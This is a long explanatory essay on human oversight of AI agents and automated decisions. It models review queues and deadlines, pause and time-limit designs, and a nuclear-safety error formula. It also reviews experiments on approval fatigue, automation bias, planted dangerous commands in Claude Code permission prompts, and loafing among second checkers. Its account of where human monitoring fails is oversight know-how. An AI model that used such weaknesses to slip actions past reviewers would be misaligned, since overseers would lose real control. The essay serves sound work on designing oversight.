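An organisation can protect its reviewers by limiting the cases that reach them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes giving each submitter an allowance of cases that enter the review queue directly, with further cases incurring a cost before they enter. It also relies on Little's law, which states that the average time in a queue equals the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per hour. A backlog of 45 cases at nine an hour means a delay of about five hours, so a manager can often tell in advance that decisions will come too late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that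 are easy to reverse. These measures keep review meaningful but make the software somewhat slower.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefits office now stops payments one at a time throughout the day. The officials receive nine proposed stoppages an hour, and each official can review ten an hour. A stoppage takes effect two hours after it enters the first queue. Each official recognises a wrongful stoppage 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. One objection is enough to cancel a stoppage, but the payment software acts on objections only after the last official has finished.

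The example also assumes that the officials work without breaks, every case goes through every stage, and notification, handover and execution take no time. Its other assumptions are those of the simple queueing model.

A case spends an average of 1/(10 − 9) = 1 hour at each stage. The probability that it clears one stage within t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which is 86.5 per cent for two hours. In this model, times at successive stages are independent, so the probability that a case clears two stages within a total of t hours is 1 − e^(−t)(1 + t), or 59.4 per cent for two hours. For three stages it is 1 − e^(−t)(1 + t + t²/2), or 32.3 per cent. Multiplying these probabilities by the catch rates gives the share of wrongful stoppages that the office prevents.

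| Stages | Wrongful stoppages someone catches | Cases finished within two hours | Wrongful stoppages prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 86.5% | 61% |
| Two | 91% | 59.4% | 54% |
| Three | 97.3% | 32.3% | 31% |

With three officials, the office finds more errors than with one or two, but about half as many households benefit as with one. If the office also kept its original rule that all three must agree to a correction, the chain would prevent only 11 per cent (34.3 per cent of 32.3 per cent).

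The result changes if any official can halt the process alone, with immediate effect. The first official catches 70 per cent of wrongful stoppages and finishes in time in 86.5 per cent of cases. The second catches a further 21 per cent, 59.4 per cent of them in time, and the third a further 6.3 per cent, 32.3 per cent of them in time. Together they prevent 60.5 + 12.5 + 2.0 = 75 per cent of wrongful stoppages. Under this rule, adding a stage cannot reduce influence as long as it does not make the earlier officials slower or less careful.

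With a 24-hour window, nearly every case completes all three stages in time, and the chain that must finish prevents 97 per cent. The chain's usefulness also depends on the workload, as the next table shows for a two-hour window.

| Arrivals an hour | One stage | Two stages, both must finish | Three stages, all must finish | Three stages, any one can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 93% |
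| 9 | 61% | 54% | 31% | 75% |
| 9.5 | 44% | 24% | 8% | 50% |

At 8 arrivals an hour, two approval stages work better than one or three. An office that adds a second stage in a quiet month could therefore prevent more errors at first, but it would do better with one stage once arrivals rise to 9 an hour.

Small changes in the officials' pace matter just as much. Suppose each official spends five minutes on a case instead of six, and each minute of review finds the same share of the errors still undetected. An official's catch rate then falls from 70 to 63 per cent, but each can handle 12 cases an hour. The three-stage chain now finishes 94 per cent of cases in time and prevents 89 per cent of wrongful stoppages, up from 31. Slightly less careful review gives the officials far more influence because they had been working so close to their limit.

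The office could organise the same three people in two other ways, both of which would do much better than the chain that must finish. If they shared one queue and only one of them reviewed each case, the average wait would be about 12 seconds and the office would prevent 70 per cent of wrongful stoppages. If all three received each case at the same time and any of them could prevent the stoppage, the office would prevent between 84 and 94 per cent, depending on how often their queues were long at the same time.

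### What happens while a case waits

In the worked example, a stoppage goes ahead unless someone cancels it in time. If the office held each stoppage until the last official had finished, there would be no deadline to miss, and the three-stage chain would prevent 97 per cent of wrongful stoppages however slow it was. This would also delay valid stoppages by three hours on average, and the office would keep paying those households in the meantime, which would be a small expense for most benefits offices.

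Delay preserves the reviewer's veto if the default is to hold the action, but removes it if the default is to proceed. Holding an action can also do serious harm. Disconnecting an infected computer does little good if the infection spreads while three people consider a program's proposal to do so. Blocking a prescription can delay treatment, as happened in one hospital trial. An organisation therefore has to choose the default for each kind of action by comparing the harm from an hour's delay with the harm from a mistake that nobody stops.

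A hold also needs the right scope. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if an agent continues with other work while one action awaits review, later steps may already depend on that action by the time a reviewer rejects it. If everything stops, one doubtful case can block unrelated, low-risk work. The organisation should specify whether a hold pauses the single action, the whole task or every agent. It should also specify what ends the hold and how the system rejects outdated approvals. It may need an emergency exception too, provided that somebody records who used it, why, and what must happen afterwards. Without a record, people under pressure will start treating approval as optional.

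### Pauses, restarts and time limits

The next table compares four arrangements for the three officials at nine cases an hour. It assumes that each official also mistakenly objects to 10 per cent of valid stoppages.

| Arrangement | Wrongful stoppages prevented | Valid stoppages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead after two hours unless all three have finished and one has objected | 31% | 9% |
| Goes ahead after two hours unless any official has paused it | 75% | 17% |
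| Held until all three have finished, cancelled if one objects | 97% | 27% |
| Held for two hours, then cancelled unless all three have approved | 99% | 76% |

Pausing first and reviewing later separates the urgent decision from the difficult one. In the original example, the caseworker who spotted the error at 2 p.m. could have paused the list immediately, and the lawyer's signature at 6:40 would have been soon enough. A person needs only a reasonable suspicion to pause a process, and a mistaken pause is easier to repair than a mistaken cancellation. This design suits actions that people can suspend without much harm, but not an aircraft in flight or a program that controls a ventilator, unless something else can take over.

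A related design lets one person stop a process but requires several to restart it. The extra approvals then apply only while the process is stopped, when taking time is usually safer. They also make it harder for one manager to restart a faulty program under pressure. But restart reviews need their own staff time. In the example, officials would mistakenly pause about 17 per cent of valid stoppages, which would create roughly 1.5 more reviews an hour if nearly all stoppages were valid. The first official would then face 10.5 cases an hour with the capacity for 10, and the queue would grow without limit. If restarting is slow, people may also hesitate to stop a process that looks only slightly wrong.

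A time limit with a stated default guarantees that every case ends. In *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, Besanson (2026) describes a purchasing agent whose orders of €50,000 or more need a manager's approval. If the manager doesn't decide within 600 seconds, the system denies the order. Besanson argues that allowing the order instead would make the check worthless when managers are busiest.

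That is right about the veto, but denying orders can also do harm. If one manager could review 10 orders an hour and 9 arrived, only 15 per cent would get a decision within ten minutes, assuming that expired orders kept their place in the queue. The system would deny the other 85 per cent without anyone having judged them. With three managers sharing the queue, about 80 per cent would get a decision in time. A time limit therefore works only if there are enough reviewers. Otherwise most orders will be decided by default, and staff who need their orders approved will press for approval by default.

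Besanson proposes treating review as too slow if the average wait is longer than the window in which an action can still be undone. This test is a useful warning, but passing it doesn't ensure timely review, because some decisions take much longer than average. In the simple model, if the average time from arrival to decision equals the window, 37 per cent of decisions still come too late. To bring that down to 5 per cent, the average has to be about a third of the window.

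### How nuclear analysts combine error and delay

Analysts of nuclear power plants face the same problem when they estimate whether operators will respond to an emergency correctly and in time. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) set out a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The method calculates the probability that a human action fails as

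P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

P_c is the probability that people make an error in detecting, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating, even with enough time. P_t is the probability that they need more time than they have. The probability of success, (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t), has the same form as functional influence. For the benefits office with one official, P_c is 0.3 and P_t is 0.135, which gives a 61 per cent chance of success. With three officials who must all finish, one after another, P_c falls to 0.027 but P_t rises to 0.677, which lowers the chance of success to 31 per cent.

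An analyst calculates the time available by taking the period from the start of the event until action no longer helps, and subtracting the delay before operators receive and acknowledge a warning. The time available corresponds to W in the formula for functional influence, and the time required corresponds to R. The NRC includes authorising decisions through "authorization chains" in the time required. The time required runs until the plant reaches the necessary condition, so the time to cool a reactor includes the cooling itself, which usually takes far longer than starting it.

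Both times are uncertain, so the method needs a probability distribution for each. Analysts can estimate the time available from computer simulations of the plant, engineering calculations or expert judgment. They can estimate the time required from operating records, simulator exercises and interviews, and should ask about the slowest crews as well as the average ones. The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, which allows for a few crews that take much longer than the rest.

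An NRC example shows how much the slow cases matter. Half of all crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times follow lognormal distributions, the chance of running out of time is 0.29 per cent. A different distribution for the time available, fitted to the same two percentiles, raises the estimate to 2.5 per cent. If the analyst treats the time available as exactly 30 minutes, the estimate falls to 0.013 per cent. An organisation that compares a typical review time with a fixed deadline also makes the mistake of ignoring variation.

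Estimating P_c requires data on how often people err in similar tasks and how conditions such as poor training or frequent interruptions change that rate. Time pressure counts toward P_c, not P_t, because it makes people err more often even if they finish in time. Much of the data comes from tasks in which people checked their own work or had a colleague check it, so an analyst who lowers the estimate further for a second checker may count the same check twice.

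The formula rests on limited evidence about timing. Only two of the NRC's 27 tables of human-error data cover uncertainty in the time a task requires. The NRC also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to gather expert advice on estimating the time available and the time required, including the limitations of doing so. One shortcut in the method uses control-room data to set the spread of the time required, which the NRC warns may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant.

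The formula also applies to AI oversight, but the nuclear numbers do not. Physics largely determines how long operators have before a reactor core is damaged, and crews rehearse their response in simulators. An AI agent may take many kinds of action, each with its own window for intervention. For example, a reviewer may have all day to stop a draft email but be unable to recall it once it is sent. The time required to intervene is easier to estimate, because approval software can record when each case arrived, when someone opened it and when the decision took effect. An organisation would need those times for its slowest cases and busiest hours, and a separate estimate of the window for each kind of action.

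## Experiments with one reviewer and a machine

Most of the worked examples so far assume that one reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong decisions. Experimenters can measure the real figure by planting errors among a machine's recommendations or requests.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several reasons why the rate may be low. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. Approval fatigue sets in when people stop paying close attention after approving many requests in a row. If fatigue is the main problem, reviewers should start well and get worse. If anchoring is the main problem, they should do better when they judge each case before seeing the machine's answer.

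### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets an AI agent write software and run commands for a user. Under manual review, the agent asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one routine prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

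Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the planted command. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, because five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Showing fewer routine prompts might therefore raise the catch rate among late reviewers to only about 17 per cent. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

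Anthropic also tested the same commands with an automatic program that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and did equally well in long and short sessions. To match it, 16 testers would have to review each command independently, with one refusal enough to stop it. Part of the gap arises because the program only looks for dangerous actions, while the testers also had coding work to finish. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of AI agents generally have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.

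The testers added little to what the program found. The program blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the program allowed. These counts imply that testers refused 15 per cent of the commands the program blocked but only 5 per cent of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent of the program's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Using both checks on every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

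These figures cover only dangerous commands. A program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so a full comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that each check blocks. The experiment tested one kind of task, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it made the automatic check the default, and it reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

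The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and people may look more carefully when a command could delete their own files. Evidence from another task suggests that stakes help but do not solve the problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it. When right answers were rewarded and wrong ones penalised, participants followed the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. Outside the laboratory, Claude Code's users work on their own code and approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though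 most of those prompts are probably harmless.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A low catch rate late in a session could mean that the reviewer is tired or has come to rely on the machine. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) could separate these explanations in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, because half of their participants also judged every case without help. Their randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, involved 48 people whom they describe as physicians: 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in supervised training and 11 experienced doctors.

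Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first ten cases, six in the next ten, five in the next ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

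Participants classified 81 per cent of the first ten sounds correctly, which is worse than the AI system would have done alone. By the last ten, their accuracy had fallen to 58 per cent. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the unaided judgments did not become significantly less accurate over the 40 cases. Participants could still tell normal hearts from abnormal ones about as well as before, but the wrong recommendations led them to misclassify sounds.

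In the last ten cases, participants could be right only by rejecting the recommendation, so their accuracy of 58 per cent means they rejected 58 per cent of the recommendations. Yet only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Most had repeatedly disagreed with the system without concluding that it was failing. A high override rate therefore does not show that reviewers have recognised a malfunction.

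People who see one case at a time have little chance to notice such a pattern. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find it, because they can track results across many patients. Showing reviewers how often they have disagreed with recent recommendations might also help, although the trial did not test this.

Every participant went through the four levels of reliability in the same order, and reliability fell to zero just as the mismatched pictures appeared. The trial therefore cannot show which of these two changes produced the results in the last ten cases. A real fault might be subtler or come and go. On the other hand, a doctor on a ward could examine the patient and consult other test results, while the participants had only the recording and a few details about the patient.

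### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A common proposal for reducing anchoring is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In the heart-sound trial, 24 participants did this and could revise their answer after seeing the machine's recommendation, while the other 24 saw the recommendation first. The first group therefore began with an independent check, which became a primed check when they revised their answers.

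The researchers expected judging first to help, but it did not. In the last ten cases, participants who judged first got 52 per cent right, barely better than chance, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. The standard error of this difference, calculated from the spread of the scores, is about seven percentage points. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that judging first does harm, although doing so failed to protect these participants.

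The participants failed even though, once the AI system became unreliable, their unaided judgments were more accurate than the answers they gave after seeing its recommendations. Their confidence in those unaided judgments fell as the trial went on, although the judgments were no less accurate, and it fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

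An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, then at Harvard, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept a machine's advice. One design required people to give an answer before they saw the advice. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation immediately. They worked best for people who already tended to reason things through, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. However, users like such designs less, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes in its review of this research.

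The results differ partly because the 2021 result comes from comparing several designs against advice that came with an explanation, whereas the heart-sound trial changed only the order of the two steps.

Participants' beliefs about the machine probably matter more. Suppose a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with a system that is right 96 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The system will be right in about six of every seven such disagreements, so it is sensible for the doctor to defer, whether or not the doctor answered first. The participants' mistake was to keep believing an accuracy figure that was no longer true, and judging first gave them no information about the change.

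Judging first is also more likely to help when the reviewer can settle a disagreement with the machine, because the disagreement is then a reason to look for more evidence. A participant who heard a murmur that the AI system had not reported could only play the same recording again, but a caseworker at the benefits office who disagreed with the software about a household's income could look at the payslips.

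An organisation could also record the reviewer's first answer and the machine's answer, then send disagreements to somebody else instead of asking the same reviewer to choose. The reviewer's first judgment would then count even if the reviewer later lost confidence in it. This would create another queue, so it suits cases that can wait and stages where disagreements are fairly rare.

### When the machine gives reasons

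Many designers expect reviewers to judge a recommendation better if it comes with reasons. Researchers at Harvard Business School and other institutions tested this with 228 people who screened proposals for a health innovation competition. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the design and early results. Of the screeners, 72 were connected with MIT Solve, which runs the competition, and 156 were students or recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions on 48 real proposals. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or a GPT-4 recommendation with its written rationale.

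The next table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched the AI recommendation. Without AI help, the screeners did not see the recommendation, so the first row shows how often the two happened to agree.

| What screeners saw | All proposals | AI recommended rejection | AI recommended passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 54% | 38% | 78% |
| Recommendation only | 73% | about 60% | 88% |
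| Recommendation and rationale | 75% | about 65% | 88% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. The rationale added only two percentage points overall, but it raised agreement by 12 points when the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, such as whether a proposal deserved an outside reader's time. It made no significant difference when the grounds were factual, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

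More agreement is an improvement if the recommendations are good. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with in-depth expert evaluations of the proposals. Screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, but adding rationales brought no further gain. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a newer version of the study found an improvement only when the recommendations came without rationales. In that version, the rationales made screeners more likely to reject proposals that an expert panel thought should advance.

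The screeners had little time to test the AI's reasons, because a countdown on the screen gave them two and a half minutes for each proposal. The AI wrote about 200 words on each of five criteria. At 240 words a minute, that would take around four minutes to read, not counting the proposal itself. Screeners who did more clicking around the page were more likely to override a rejection based on factual criteria, especially when they had the AI's rationale. This may mean that reasons help people who examine them, or that people who already disagreed went looking for support.

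Experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), also suggest that reasons are useful when the reader can check them. On visual puzzles, people who read a written explanation recovered from 16 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw only its estimated probability of being right. With 20 people in each group, the differences between groups on this task narrowly missed statistical significance. On questions from a law school admission test, people recovered from more mistakes with explanations (47.5 per cent) than with probabilities (35 per cent). A reader can compare an explanation of a logical argument with the argument's text, but has to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes.

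For an approval stage, this favours reasons that point to something in the file. A reviewer can quickly verify "The declared income is a yearly figure". "This household's circumstances do not appear to justify support" sounds like a reason, but it contains nothing the reviewer can look up.

### Repeated approvals and rare decisions by experts

All of these experiments involved quick decisions, and most involved long series of them, so they are good evidence about stages where one person approves many similar cases. Reviewers there may miss most errors even when they are fresh, and asking them to answer before they see the machine's answer, or showing them its reasons, will not reliably fix this. An organisation should not assume that these reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors unless it has measured this.

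Expertise offers some protection against wrong suggestions, but the amount varies between experiments. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent in the least experienced group and from 82 to 45.5 per cent in the most experienced group. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference, though only 11 participants had much of it.

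Experts can also defer on a small number of larger decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal analysis an AI agent to help them study a dataset and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. With only four choices each, repetition can hardly explain this. But because neither option was wrong, the result measures the agent's influence, not the specialists' ability to catch an error.

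None of these designs resembles a committee of engineers that meets twice a year to decide whether a system is safe to release. Its members may have weeks to investigate, sources of information other than the machine, and their reputations at stake, all of which could make them far more careful than a tester clicking through prompts. But they also get little practice at recognising a bad proposal, and may face pressure to approve a project that has already cost a great deal. The experiments cannot show whether the reasons for care outweigh these disadvantages.

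Such decisions are hard to study experimentally because they are rare. Estimating a catch rate of around 50 per cent to within ten percentage points takes nearly 100 planted errors. If one were planted each month, a committee would need eight years to review them all, and its members would soon suspect a test. Researchers can simulate the decision with many experts, but a simulation lacks the consequences that might make the experts careful.

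Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests, which suggests that the kind of approval matters. A plan may contain more to disagree with, so the difference does not prove that people read plans more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment did not test how well they do so.

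## Experiments with a second checker

If one reviewer misses many errors, an organisation may add another. How much this helps depends on whether each reviewer still works about as hard as they would alone. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin who has led much of the research on checkers, notes that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a teammate performs well, and when members duplicate one another's work. All three conditions can occur in an approval chain.

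Working with others can also make people try harder. They may compete with a partner, or make up for one they consider weak. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, an overview of research on teamwork, describes laboratory and field studies in which people worked harder in groups, especially when they felt that others depended on them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which of these effects prevails among checkers.

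Checkers can work at the same time, like two pilots watching an autopilot, or one after the other, like two nurses who each calculate a dose. Most approval chains use checkers one after the other, but researchers have mostly studied checkers working at the same time, and those studies have given more discouraging results.

### Two people watching the same system

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, do the work of a chemical plant's control room for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and supervised an automated system that regulated reaction chambers. For each chamber, the screen showed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action that would follow. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening two sensor readings, but they had to start within five seconds.

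One group did all three tasks alone. Members of the other group believed they shared the supervision with a partner at the next workstation. Neither partner could see what the other had checked, and the researchers said they would evaluate only the team's result.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. People with a partner each checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. At first, pairs clearly checked more than people working alone, but the difference nearly disappeared as people working alone began to check more.

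The pairs lost coverage because each person checked fewer diagnoses, not because both partners checked the same ones. Two people each checking 112 independently chosen diagnoses would have covered about 137 between them. At 85 each, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the pairs did.

The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured how often people checked but not whether they caught failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants could also find failures. As before, they did several tasks at once and supervised an automated system either alone or with a partner. Some participants with partners expected the researchers to judge only the team, while others expected feedback on their own performance after the session.

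Participants who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, these teams did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

A 25 per cent drop in each person's detection rate would not usually cancel the benefit of a second checker. Someone who catches 70 per cent of failures alone would then catch 52.5 per cent, but two such people would together catch 77 per cent if their misses were independent. The partners may therefore have tended to miss the same failures. Or people working alone may already have caught nearly all the failures, since the drop cancels the team's advantage once a single person catches about 89 per cent. The advantage may also have been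 too small for the experiments to detect.

The finding about feedback is more useful to an organisation than the size of the loss. Participants worked harder because they expected somebody to look at their individual results, even though the feedback would come only at the end. An office could create the same expectation by recording what each reviewer found and discussing it with them, instead of recording only whether the chain of reviewers made the right decision.

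Earlier studies of simulated flight crews had also found no benefit from a second person. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, compares 48 students who worked alone with 48 two-person crews. Both groups kept a simulated aircraft on course and responded to events on a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced most events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and six times recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

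On average, participants failed to respond to 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in a 2000 journal article. In a parallel study at NASA Ames, two-pilot crews also made such errors, but it had no single pilots for comparison.

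The student co-pilots were in a weaker position than a second approver usually is. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to get the pilot to act. Co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they watched. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer who has time to read a case and can stop it alone.

Training made more difference than adding a second person. Participants who learned about people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids followed 2.59 of the wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither telling participants that they must verify every recommendation nor adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen produced a significant improvement. No form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that participants missed.

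*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, a systematic review by McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), includes nine studies from outside health care, two of them in aviation and three in chemical manufacturing. None showed that two people detected errors better than one. The review's evidence is limited and mostly of fair quality, and experiments with people who check one after the other contradict its overall result.

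### One inspector after another

Cymek and Manzey (2022) used the chemical plant setting again, with a quality-control task that participants did alone or as one of two people in sequence, alongside two other tasks. As Cymek recounts, neither person made less effort when the second did not know the first one's results. Other participants saw the results of a highly reliable first inspector before doing their own check. They checked much less than people working alone, missed more defects, and did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Yet under both arrangements, the pairs together checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals did.

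Cymek then tested whether the same would happen when inspectors had only one task. In two experiments published in 2024, participants searched 320 images for a letter E hidden in visual noise among Fs. The images imitated mammograms, and only one in ten contained an E. Participants used the mouse to move a small window that sharpened the blurred image beneath it, so Cymek could record how long they searched and how much of each image they saw. After about nine seconds, a coloured frame signalled that it was time to move on, but participants could take longer.

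The first experiment used independent checks. Twenty people worked alone, 19 believed they were first inspectors and 21 believed they were second inspectors. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the results of supposed partners afterwards. People who believed they had a partner spent about as long on each image as people working alone, so there was no sign of loafing, even though they expected to be evaluated only as a team.

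People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and the pairs found 71 per cent. Two independent inspectors who each caught 40 per cent would together find about 64 per cent. The pairs exceeded this because their members did slightly better than the people working alone, finding 50 per cent in the first position and 46 per cent in the second. Those differences were not statistically significant and may have arisen by chance.

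The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the session compared with 1.6 for one person, but they found about 11 more targets, or eight for each additional false alarm. Few organisations would refuse that trade-off. However, the task had a clear right answer, because an E was either present or absent. Two officials judging whether a family deserves support are likely to disagree about many more decisions that are sound.

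The second experiment used primed checks, with 19 people in each group. Second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner, but Cymek had placed them. The apparent partner found every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last, as a reliable colleague might after getting tired or distracted. The next table gives the results. The figures for targets found cover only the last quarter, when every inspector had to find them without help.

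| Who inspected | Seconds per image | Targets found | False alarms in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 7.6 | 36% | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 44% | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 34% | 0.4 |
| Pair | 16.0 | 67% | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also found almost as many targets as people working alone, with far fewer false alarms, so they were not rubber-stamping the first inspector's results. Part of the gap in time arose because first inspectors, who expected a partner to see their marks, searched for longer than people working alone, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Passing on the first inspector's results may therefore make the first inspector more careful and the second less careful.

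These results are evidence that added checks can help. In both the 2022 and 2024 experiments, two people together found more than one person alone, even in the arrangement that gave the second person the most reason to relax. Less effort at one stage therefore does not necessarily mean that the whole chain catches less.

The size of the gain is less certain, especially for primed checks. Each pair in the table combines a real first inspector with a second inspector who saw invented marks instead of that first inspector's marks. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. A second inspector who saw such incomplete work might have searched harder, or might have trusted it and missed the same targets.

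In the experiments, a pair also spent about twice as long in total on each image as one person did. Cymek thinks inspectors would probably have found more with less time pressure. Giving one person 16 seconds per image might have achieved much of the same gain, but no group tested this. An organisation with money for a second reviewer should also consider halving the first reviewer's caseload.

### A robot as the first inspector

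People who review an AI system's output are often the second checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this situation with 42 students who looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while the others received boards that an industrial robot seemed to have already marked for defects. These students had watched the robot photograph boards and could hear it moving behind a partition, but the researchers had prepared the marks in advance.

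For the first three quarters of the session, the robot marked every defect. In the last quarter, it left five of 24 defects unmarked. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups did not differ in how long they searched or how much of each board they uncovered, and both said they had tried hard and done well. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

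This is a harder problem than deliberate loafing. In the letter experiment, second inspectors tended to agree less than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, which suggests that some knew they were checking more quickly. A manager can discuss that choice with them. The people working after the robot apparently did not notice any change, and their review times would not have revealed one, though planted errors could have.

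The human check was still worth having. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects in the whole session, or 95 per cent, while people working alone found about 80 per cent. If people left the correct marks in place, the robot and its human checker together found 98 per cent. But on average the checkers overlooked 1.7 of the five defects the robot missed, more than twice as many as people working alone. A reliable machine and a less watchful human can therefore catch more together than either would alone.

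It is uncertain how far this applies to AI systems without a body. The researchers chose a robot because people tend to treat a physical machine as a social partner. But in the heart-sound trial, physicians also followed wrong advice from software on a screen. For an organisation, it may matter little whether a reviewer has become less careful because they see the system as a teammate or as a tool.

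Laboratory sessions may also misrepresent how much people relax at work. *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) reports Onnasch's prediction that losses would be much larger in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The Münster group's field studies suggest instead that people at work often try harder in groups. Both could be right about different jobs. The third official to sign a form has good reason to feel dispensable, unlike a surgeon's assistant, who knows that the team cannot manage without them.

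### What makes the second checker useful

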